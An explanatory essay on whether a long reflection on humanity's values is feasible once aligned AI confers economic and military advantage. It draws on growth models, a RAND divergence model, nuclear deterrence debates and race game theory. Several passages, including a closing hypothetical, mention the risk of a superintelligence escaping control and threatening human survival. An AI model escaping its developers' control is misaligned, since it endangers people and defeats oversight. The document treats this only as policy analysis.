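# Can humanity take its time to reflect once aligned AI offers economic and military advantage?

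## What is a long reflection, and what does aligned AI change about it?

The long reflection is a proposal that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end it or permanently ruin its prospects. Humanity would then spend a long time working out what kind of future is worth having, and only afterwards take steps that it could not undo, such as settling other star systems. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 onwards and Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

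The motive for a long reflection is that most people in most periods confidently accepted practices that now look atrocious, such as slavery. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill presumes that the present generation has similar prejudices and thinks it very unlikely that anyone yet holds the one true theory of ethics. A civilization that spread across the galaxy with a serious moral error built in might find the error very hard to correct.

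### Safety first, then thought

Ord's strategy has three phases: existential security, the long reflection, and the achievement of humanity's potential. He uses "existential security" to mean that the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". Such a catastrophe could be extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity cannot recover.

The second half of the phrase matters as much as the first. *What is existential security* reproduces a numerical example from Ord that shows why. If the risk stood at 1% per century and never fell, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries. If the risk fell by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the risks of all future centuries would add up to about 10%, and humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

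The same arithmetic applies to the reflection itself. At a steady risk of 1% per century, a 500-year reflection would have about a 95% chance of reaching its end, a 10,000-year reflection about a 37% chance, and a million-year reflection almost none. The longer proposals therefore depend on a world far safer than today's.

In passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the purpose of the long reflection is to reach a final verdict on which kind of future is best. That verdict could be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Reasoning may not settle every dispute, in which case the aim would be the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In a note, Ord imagines a bargain that divides the galaxies among different worldviews. The terms of a bargain usually depend on what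 each side can offer, so the distribution of power during the reflection could shape its result without changing anyone's mind about ethics.

Ord's long reflection would postpone only actions that could fix a large part of the long-run future. He expects ordinary life and progress in most fields to continue, and compares the reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual work went on for centuries across many fields while most people got on with other things. Humanity would not have to finish the whole inquiry before acting, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its goal before each irreversible step. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), is not sure that the reflection would be a distinct phase. He thinks it might continue into the deep future and take up new questions as they arise.

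Estimates of the length differ by a factor of thousands. The economist Hanson (2021) quotes a summary of them in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)"; Greaves and colleagues (2019) perhaps tens of thousands of years; Wei Dai (2019) thousands or millions; and MacAskill, in the 2018 interview, perhaps a million. These are guesses, and nobody seems to have derived them from an account of how fast moral inquiry moves. MacAskill argues that the Earth has perhaps half a billion to a billion years left and the stars about a hundred trillion, so a delay of a million years would use up one hundred-millionth of the time available. That is a reason to tolerate a long reflection if one turns out to be necessary, but it isn't an estimate of how long the reflection would take.

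MacAskill has since placed the long reflection within a broader idea, which he calls viatopia ("by way of this place"). *Viatopia*, a Forethought essay from January 2026, defines it as an intermediate state from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares this to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia would look like, and he allows that there may be others.

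MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes material abundance, technological capability, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and the preservation of many possible futures. These goals can conflict. A race to deploy advanced AI could deliver abundance and technology quickly while weakening the ability to coordinate and closing off some possible futures. MacAskill asks whether to accelerate AI, for the sake of cures and wealth, or to slow down and invest in wisdom and security. He warns that a society without a positive vision will default to whatever markets and geopolitics produce.

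### What intent alignment settles

AI safety researchers commonly call an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, which is much narrower than doing what is good. Christiano (2018) gives this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same property.

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples, wrongly believing that their employer prefers them to oranges, is still aligned, because his definition concerns motive, not knowledge or skill. Christiano also separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from figuring out what the right thing is, and his definition covers only the first.

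Intent alignment is a relation between an AI and its operator, and it implies nothing about how operators treat one another. Suppose two rival governments each have a perfectly intent-aligned system. The systems will help them deliberate for a century if both want that, but they will be working just as correctly if they help each government pursue a decisive lead by next spring. Solving alignment would remove one great danger, an AI that pursues its own aims, but human rivalry would remain and the rivals would have better tools.

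In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill similarly distinguished between getting an AI to do what its user wants, working out what a whole society wants, and working out what people ought to want. He was by far the most worried about the last, because he expected that most of the world would never ask that question. He also said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell a well-controlled AI to figure out what is right and then do it, since that would throw away the options that the reflection is meant to preserve.

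Developers could build something less compliant than Christiano's assistant. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill described a spectrum from wholly obedient AI, which he compared to a hammer, to AI with goals entirely its own. He favors AI between these extremes, with some prosocial drives, that helps users think about their values and about other people. Such AI might discourage the uglier forms of competition, but it seems unlikely to stop the race, because most ways of winning are respectable. A decent assistant would still help a firm build a cheaper factory or develop a new drug before its competitor does.

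### What AI could add to a reflection

The same systems could also make the reflection itself much better. In an AI-amplified reflection, AI would help with research, argument, forecasting and negotiation. In MacAskill's 2018 version, AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from, while humans keep the judgment of right and wrong or hand it over only gradually. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) describes more everyday tools: assistants that help people act in line with their long-term values, automated forecasting and scenario planning, systems that speed up negotiation in large groups, and ways for parties to verify cooperation without exposing sensitive data. The verification tools are directly relevant to the rivalry that remains even when AI is aligned.

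MacAskill has already found AI useful in philosophy. He told Wiblin that ChatGPT Pro had let him formalize parts of a theory in population ethics (the study of how to value populations of different sizes) that required mathematics beyond his training. This is one philosopher's experience, and the AI helped him work out a theory more than choose its premises, which is where moral disagreements tend to persist.

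*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, says that AI-assisted reflection might at some point make more progress in a few years than humans could make in 1,000. It also reports that Ord never meant his proposal to be very exact, and it treats a 1,000-year freeze on progress as untenable. A reader objects in a comment that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people keep testing them against the world, in ethics as in other fields. If the reader is right, part of the reflection has to proceed at the pace of human experience, even if AI can reason much faster.

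AI that can compress a millennium of philosophy into five years can probably also compress a great deal of engineering, commerce and weapons research into the same period. Calendar time is then a poor measure of whether a reflection is long. The relevant measure is how far deliberation has progressed relative to how much the world has changed in the meantime.

### Where the difficulty lies

In Ord's sequence, humanity first reaches safety, then reflects, and only then takes irreversible action. Intent-aligned AI could arrive before humanity reaches safety, while states and companies are still competing and no institution exists that could protect a pause. It would make the reflection more promising but also give everyone a reason not to wait for it.

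Pressure to use aligned AI for gain makes a long reflection harder. An actor who holds back forgoes profits, discoveries and military strength, and has reason to fear that a rival will not hold back. Ord's allowance for ordinary progress does little to solve this problem, because progress at the speed of advanced AI may reorder the world without anyone taking a step that looks irreversible.

Those who do not wait grow richer and stronger, which gives them more influence over the deliberation. MacAskill worried in 2018 that a sudden leap in AI could leave the long-run future to the idiosyncratic preferences of a small number of people. By 2026 he also expected people with total power to reflect less well on their values, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with others.

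Meanwhile, people using the AI would deploy weapons, settle space and create new kinds of minds with interests of their own before anyone had concluded whether they should. Some of these actions might produce lock-in, after which far fewer long-run outcomes would remain likely.

In 2018, an interviewer asked MacAskill how likely the long reflection was, given the way the world works. He declined to give a number but thought it very unlikely to happen, though he believed careful work could raise the chance.

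### Three meanings of "unhurried"

Someone who wants an unhurried reflection could mean any of three conditions, and a reflection can meet one but fail another.

*No deadline.* Nothing outside the inquiry sets a date by which it must finish. A treaty that suspended all space settlement for thirty years would set a deadline, even if no party gained an advantage over another in that time. An ongoing risk of extinction works like a deadline with an uncertain date, because the longer people take, the more likely they are to die out before they finish.

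*No penalty for slowness.* Under this condition, a party that keeps deliberating ends up no weaker relative to the others than if it had acted. MacAskill's figures about the lifetime of the stars suggest that humanity as a whole loses little by starting late, but they don't measure what one party loses relative to another. That loss can become large within years. If two countries' economies start at the same size, and one stands still while the country deliberates and the other doubles every year, the second will be 32 times as large as the first after five years.

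*No loss of options while waiting.* The futures that were open when the reflection began are still open when it ends. This condition can fail even if nobody falls behind. For example, two equal powers might each create billions of digital minds and grant them legal rights. Neither would gain an advantage over the other, but together they would have already settled whether such minds should exist.

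Existential security, as Ord defines it, largely removes the deadline. It also rules out the worst losses of options, because it covers unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. It does much less to protect a party that falls behind, unless the party falls so far behind that such a dystopia results. Everyone who paused to reflect could therefore still be at a disadvantage in a world entirely safe from existential catastrophe.

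Rivals could respond by agreeing to slow the competition, so that each loses less by waiting. They could instead let AI systems compete on their behalf while people deliberate, which Christiano calls decoupling. Or they could use AI to speed up the reflection, hoping to reach usable conclusions before the competition settles very much.

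## How large is the advantage from early use, and does it last?

Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) estimates that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Suppose that a country that takes time to reflect keeps growing at that rate, while a rival that starts at the same size uses AI to double its output every year. After ten years, the reflecting country's economy has grown 1.34-fold and the rival's 1,024-fold, so the rival's is about 760 times as large.

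Doubling every year is an extreme assumption. The OODA Loop news brief *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists some industry forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has spoken of 10–15% growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of 30% or more, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to allow for doublings in the 2030s. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration.

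| Leader's yearly growth (follower grows 3%) | Leader's size relative to follower after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 15% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 30% | 10 times | 105 times |
| 100% | 762 times | about 580,000 times |

If its rival's economy grew 10% a year, a country that deliberated for a decade would end up about half as rich as the rival, and countries already live with gaps that large. If the rival grew 100% a year, the slower country's economy would be a negligible share of the world's. These estimates assume that the slower country never adopts the technology and that the faster one's growth never slows.

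During the Industrial Revolution, the countries that industrialized pulled ahead of the rest. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a similar divergence. That depends on whether countries that use AI early can build on their lead or whether the others catch up.

### A model of leads that feed on themselves

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, uses a model of two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, to distinguish two kinds of lead. Both blocs have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. Sytsma calls a temporary initial lead a first-mover advantage. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer catch up.

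The model tracks gaps between the blocs. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The main gaps are in the quality of technology (Δx), the deployment of AI across the economy (Δz), hardware such as chips and data centers (Δh), and income per person (Δy). Four equations connect them, with d/dt standing for the change per year:

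- Technology: dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·Δe
- Deployment: dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(0, Δz − Δh)
- Hardware: dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh
- Income: Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How the technology gap acts on itself: negative if it fades, positive if it feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
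| λz, λh | The same for deployment and hardware | −0.36 to −0.09; −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How hard a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

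In the equations, Δe is effective deployment, the smaller of Δz and Δh, because a bloc can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, per worker. Deployment is ln(1 + ηa), where a is the number of AI agents per human worker and η is an agent's productivity relative to a human's, ranging from 1 to 16.

Sytsma runs the model with fast and slow investment. If investment responds to productivity immediately, the income gap is Δx + Δz. If it responds slowly, the capital gap moves toward the income gap at the rate at which old capital wears out, 7–12% a year. If hardware is short, Δh replaces Δz in the income equation, because software with no hardware to run on produces no income.

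Better technology makes AI useful in more places, wider use generates experience that improves the technology, and the income from both pays for more hardware. Imitation and saturation counteract these effects. For instance, a λx of −0.14 would by itself halve the technology gap about every five years.

### When the gap widens

The simplest case is the one in which hardware is plentiful and the head starts have run out. The first two equations then reduce to

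dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δz

dΔz/dt = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

Suppose that both gaps would fade if left alone, so that λx and λz are negative, and write |λx| and |λz| for the speeds at which they fade. For a given technology gap, the deployment gap settles where the push from better technology balances the fading: ρ·Δx = |λz|·Δz, or Δz = (ρ/|λz|)·Δx. Putting that into the first equation gives

dΔx/dt = (βρ/|λz| − |λx|)·Δx

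The bracket is positive, and the gap widens, exactly when βρ is greater than |λx|·|λz|. A lead can therefore grow without limit even though each part of it would fade on its own. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

The gap closes in some of his illustrative scenarios and grows in others. In the "scaling wall" scenario, AI progress stalls and rivals catch up quickly. He sets λx and λz to −0.25, β to 0.05 and ρ to 0.1. The product of the feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the decay rates (0.0625), so the gap closes. With plentiful hardware, a leader who starts 10% richer is only about 4% richer after five years.

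In the "development flywheel" scenario, λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is 0.04. The same 10% lead becomes a 24-fold lead in five years, even though an AI agent in this scenario is no more productive than a person.

Growth that fast would soon run into a shortage of hardware. Technology would then improve only as fast as the leader could build data centers out of its extra income. With fast capital, the condition for a widening gap becomes βμ > |λx|·(|λh| − μ). The flywheel scenario has μ = 0.1 and λh = −0.2, which gives 0.09 on the left and 0.02 on the right, so the gap still widens. But a 10% lead would take about 25 years to become a hundredfold lead, compared with five to six years when hardware is plentiful. The follower still wouldn't catch up, because it has less income to spend on the same scarce chips.

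The remaining cause of divergence is a positive λx, which represents an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. A technological lead then directly produces a larger one. Fading in deployment cannot restore balance, however fast it is, because βρ is positive and so always exceeds the product of a positive and a negative number.

### What the simulations found

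Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma drew each uncertain value independently and uniformly at random from its range. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and with fast or slow capital.

About 79% of the runs diverged, but in more than a third of those the income gap had not reached a hundredfold by year 20, and the leader was on average only 30% richer. Just over half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap, which requires the leader to outgrow the follower by some 26 percentage points a year. The share that reached it ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast capital. A longer head start made the gap larger but had almost no effect on whether it widened.

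Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing technology lead. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in scarce hardware, and two through the pure flywheel. In a summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

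He then lets the follower respond. In each of the hundredfold runs, the follower adopts a policy once the leader is five times as rich, and it keeps that policy until the run ends. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows research and construction. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

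| Follower's policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed against an intelligence explosion, it delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. It worked better when started earlier, preventing about a quarter of these outcomes. Sytsma concludes that a weak policy adopted early works better than a strong one adopted late. His results support this better for intelligence explosions than for the slower routes. On those routes, some delay made strong denial only slightly less effective, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. The column without an explosion is also based on only about 80 runs.

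A bloc that had paused to reflect would be the follower in this exercise. The measures that help it are forms of economic warfare, which it would have to begin while the gap still looked tolerable.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The headline share of just over half depends mostly on how Sytsma divided his draws between two views of technology. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws assume a self-reinforcing technology lead from the start, and all of those runs diverge. Of the roughly 1,500 remaining runs, only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. The relevant share is therefore about 5% for someone who expects technology to keep leaking to followers, and nearly 80% for someone convinced that an intelligence explosion would favor the leader.

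The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a chain of estimates. AI software currently improves at a rate equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the economy at large and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation. The result is the speed at which the gap would open, but the model also wrongly uses it as a coefficient that multiplies the gap. The two methods give the same speed when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that level, the gap grows faster in the model than the calculation warrants.

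The feedbacks also stay equally strong as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as a follower fell further behind, the gap would be very large but finite, rather than unlimited.

The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so an economy can expand by adding machines alone. If some work still needed people, each additional AI would contribute less while AI was a small part of the workforce, and the feedback loops that depend on deployment would be weaker. An appendix shows that this could change when a decisive economic advantage arises without ruling one out.

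Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. That would be a serious omission in a general forecast, but it is acceptable here because the question is what would happen to a long reflection once AI is aligned. The lack of third parties in the model matters more. It leaves out alliances and political responses, and a follower with allies might do better than one alone.

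### Why leads have usually eroded

The Forethought essay gives a different reason why growth could run away. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output, so a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. In the essay's simplest formula, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy would get that far, but the formula shows how a lead could widen. A country that starts twice as large as its rival is three times as large halfway to the date when its own output would become infinite, and eleven times as large nine-tenths of the way there.

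Trade complicates this. Countries that trade with each other grow as a unit, so a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

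Forethought finds diffusion, the spread of technology from its inventors to those who copy it, the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods developed elsewhere. *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites Britain's monopoly of industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which faded. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and companies grew rich from them, but no country gained lasting supremacy, and every developed country now has all three.

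AI has spread quickly so far. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had done this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

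Arbel and Tokson also name two leads that lasted for decades: stealth aircraft, and the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Both depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody has fully written down. Ideas about AI spread more easily, but the hardware that runs AI is made with these machines. The history is therefore strong evidence against a lasting lead in models, but much weaker evidence against a lasting lead through scarce hardware, as in Sytsma's model. Even if every country could build an excellent model, the country with most of the data centers would get most of the work done.

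Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that lasting economic and military advantage will go to the country that spreads AI through its schools, firms and armed forces, regardless of which country has the best model first. If so, a society that paused work on new models but kept using existing ones widely would lose less than one that paused both.

A leader could try to stop diffusion, though Forethought expects this to take a large government effort. Companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the factories and workers that could make the best use of it are. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) finds that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so export controls delay its spread but may not contain it permanently.

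Knowledge may also leak more slowly than it did in the past, when engineers published papers, changed employers and talked to one another. If AI systems did a company's research inside its own data center, far fewer people could pass anything on. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might also improve faster than anyone could copy. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes an exception for this case, although its author is skeptical that it will happen while computing power is the limiting resource. Arbel and Tokson also doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the next constraint.

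Diffusion also shortens a follower's delay more readily than it shrinks the leader's advantage in size. Suppose a follower copies everything four months late. If both economies grow 3% a year, the delay makes the leader 1% larger. If both double every year, the same delay makes the leader 26% larger, and if they double every month, 16 times as large. Forethought thinks doubling within weeks may be possible at the limits of technology. A copying delay that matters little at historical growth rates could then leave a follower with a small fraction of the leader's resources, even if there were no secrets left to discover.

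### From wealth to military superiority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Sytsma does not claim that a decisive economic advantage amounts to this, since the holder would still have to turn its wealth into usable force, and the other side would respond.

An economic lead can become a military one through scale alone. If a country's economy were a hundred times the size of its rival's, and it spent 3% of its output on its armed forces, its military budget would be three times the rival's entire output. It could afford more of every weapon and replace its losses indefinitely.

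A country of ordinary size could instead use AI to develop weapons or sensors that its rivals lack. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030 onwards. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, which makes them the part of a nuclear arsenal most likely to survive a surprise attack. The new sensors could undermine that deterrent by making the submarines easier to find.

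Neither route is quick. Turning an idea for a better drone swarm into a military advantage takes factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions about how to use the swarm. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

The largest dispute is over nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not overturn deterrence. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Now its ability to destroy a few cities makes it very dangerous to invade, and more American tanks or dollars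 would not change that.

To escape that threat, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons first or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely even with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons would destroy them all only about 5% of the time, if the failures were independent. The defender can add decoys to make this harder, and could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling small warheads into the attacker's country.

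Fearon and the OpenAI researchers disagree more about whether a defender would have time to adapt than about what is physically possible. Fearon assumes the defender would notice the new sensors and adapt, perhaps by moving its submarines to a large inland lake. A defender with comparable AI probably could, but a country that had held back on AI for a decade while its rival did a century's worth of sensing research might not know what it had to hide from. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence would itself be dangerous.

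Even an overwhelming advantage may not bring control. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was vastly stronger than its opponents but failed to impose the political order it wanted. These wars are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the United States was fighting far from home for limited stakes. But they show that destroying an opponent's army is a different task from governing its people, and AI would have to help with both.

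If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons could protect a slow country from invasion and from coercion over its most vital interests, but they would not protect its share of the world economy. The leader in Forethought's scenario outgrows everyone else without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm, so the others would have no provocation to answer with a nuclear threat. A country could therefore be safe from conquest while it deliberated and still have little bargaining power afterward.

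Governments will have to act before anyone knows which of these accounts is correct. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller points out that the fear of a disarming strike can provoke an attack even if the strike is technically impossible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the race as a whole carries a similar danger, because states may rush if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, whether or not they are right.

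## Why would actors deploy before the reflection is over?

A government can join a race even if it would prefer that nobody raced. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to explain how. The report is about developing AGI, but much of its logic also applies to using AI that already does what its operators want.

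### The race as a game

Two countries, for instance the United States and China, each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects risk reduction. They choose once, without knowing what the other will do. One country will develop AGI first and receive a payoff A. The other receives B, which covers what it gains by adopting the technology later.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the catastrophes that haste makes more likely: misuse of AI to build weapons, AGI that nobody controls, and instability between great powers.

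| One country's expected payoff | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| It accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country's best response is always to accelerate too. It suffers the loss c either way, and accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to one half.

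If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating adds g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country's expected payoff and subtracts c. When g is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger than g, they face a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it alone, but mutual racing is also stable.

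In a coordination game, whether both countries hold back or both race depends on trust. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. By holding back, it gains c − g if the rival does the same and loses g if the rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice when q is greater than g/c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, g is 12. If c is 20, each country must be more than 60% confident that the other will hold back.

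In a longer version of the game, the countries choose whether to accelerate or hold back in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn interim returns. Each can now punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating in all later rounds. This threat can keep both countries holding back if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the interim returns are higher when both hold back than when both race.

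The threat fails if the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A long reflection with an announced end date could unravel in the same way.

### What happens when the danger shrinks

Abraham and colleagues did not model a world in which researchers have solved alignment, so what follows is an inference from their payoffs. "Baseline" now means limited use of aligned AI while people deliberate, and "accelerated" means using it for all the economic and military gain it offers.

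Successful alignment would remove the danger of uncontrolled AI from the cost c, but not the dangers of misuse and great-power instability. Suppose that loss of control made up 12 of the 20 points in the example. Then c would fall to 8, less than the gain of 12 from accelerating alone, and restraint would no longer be stable. Even a smaller improvement would make restraint harder. If c fell only to 15, restraint would remain possible, but each country would have to be 80% confident that the other would hold back, instead of 60%.

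| Shared cost of acceleration (c) | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Hold back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |
| 8 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 62 |
| 0 | 70 | 82 | 58 | 70 |
| −10 | 70 | 92 | 68 | 80 |

The model leaves out the value of thinking before acting, so when c is zero, two racing countries do exactly as well as two that wait. Suppose that a completed reflection is worth r to each country, and that both lose this value if either accelerates. Restraint is then stable when c + r is greater than g. Countries with perfectly aligned AI could still wait, but only if their leaders valued the reflection itself about as much as they had feared catastrophe.

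Actors probably would not wait for the reflection to finish. Most of the people who would benefit from a wiser choice of future have not been born, and MacAskill expected that most of the world would never ask what it ought to want. A government can fear an AI disaster without agreeing with its rival about anything else, but to value a long reflection, it has to believe that its present values may be wrong.

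In the last row of the table, haste is a net benefit to everyone. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible, which is reasonable if c mainly measures the danger of uncontrolled AGI. But once AI is aligned, faster use would bring cures and income sooner, and governments might judge that these benefits outweigh the remaining dangers. They would then race without feeling caught in a dilemma. In the repeated game, mutual racing would also give both sides a higher payoff in each round than mutual restraint, so the threat of a race would not deter anyone.

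This inference depends on a substantial first-mover advantage. If A exceeded B by 20 points instead of 60, g would be only 4, and a remaining cost of 8 would keep restraint stable. Alignment might also change the rewards. An AGI is worth more to its owner if it is sure to obey, but it may then also be worth more to the country that adopts it second. The RAND model treats risks and rewards as independent, so it doesn't show which increase is larger.

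Actors could also cite safety as a reason not to wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology. Delaying it therefore tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with those other risks. A skeptical view described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further, holding that people need only work on alignment now because aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems later.

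This argument has some merit, since Ord's sequence also begins with safety and aligned AI may be the best way to achieve it. But it only supports using AI to prevent catastrophes. A government could easily claim that other uses, pursued for economic or military advantage, serve the same purpose.

### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about the race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about survival. Under those assumptions, they argue, racing exposes a state to war with its rivals, loss of control over the AI, and the destruction of its own political system, so states should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

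In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence.

Alignment would remove only the second of the three dangers. Katzke and Futerman don't divide their payoffs by danger, so their figures don't show how much confidence states would then need, but it would be more than one in nine. Fear of losing control may also restrain states less than one would expect. In their hypothetical, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that, if it abstains, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the world. If the United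 States considered these outcomes equally bad, it would build superintelligence.

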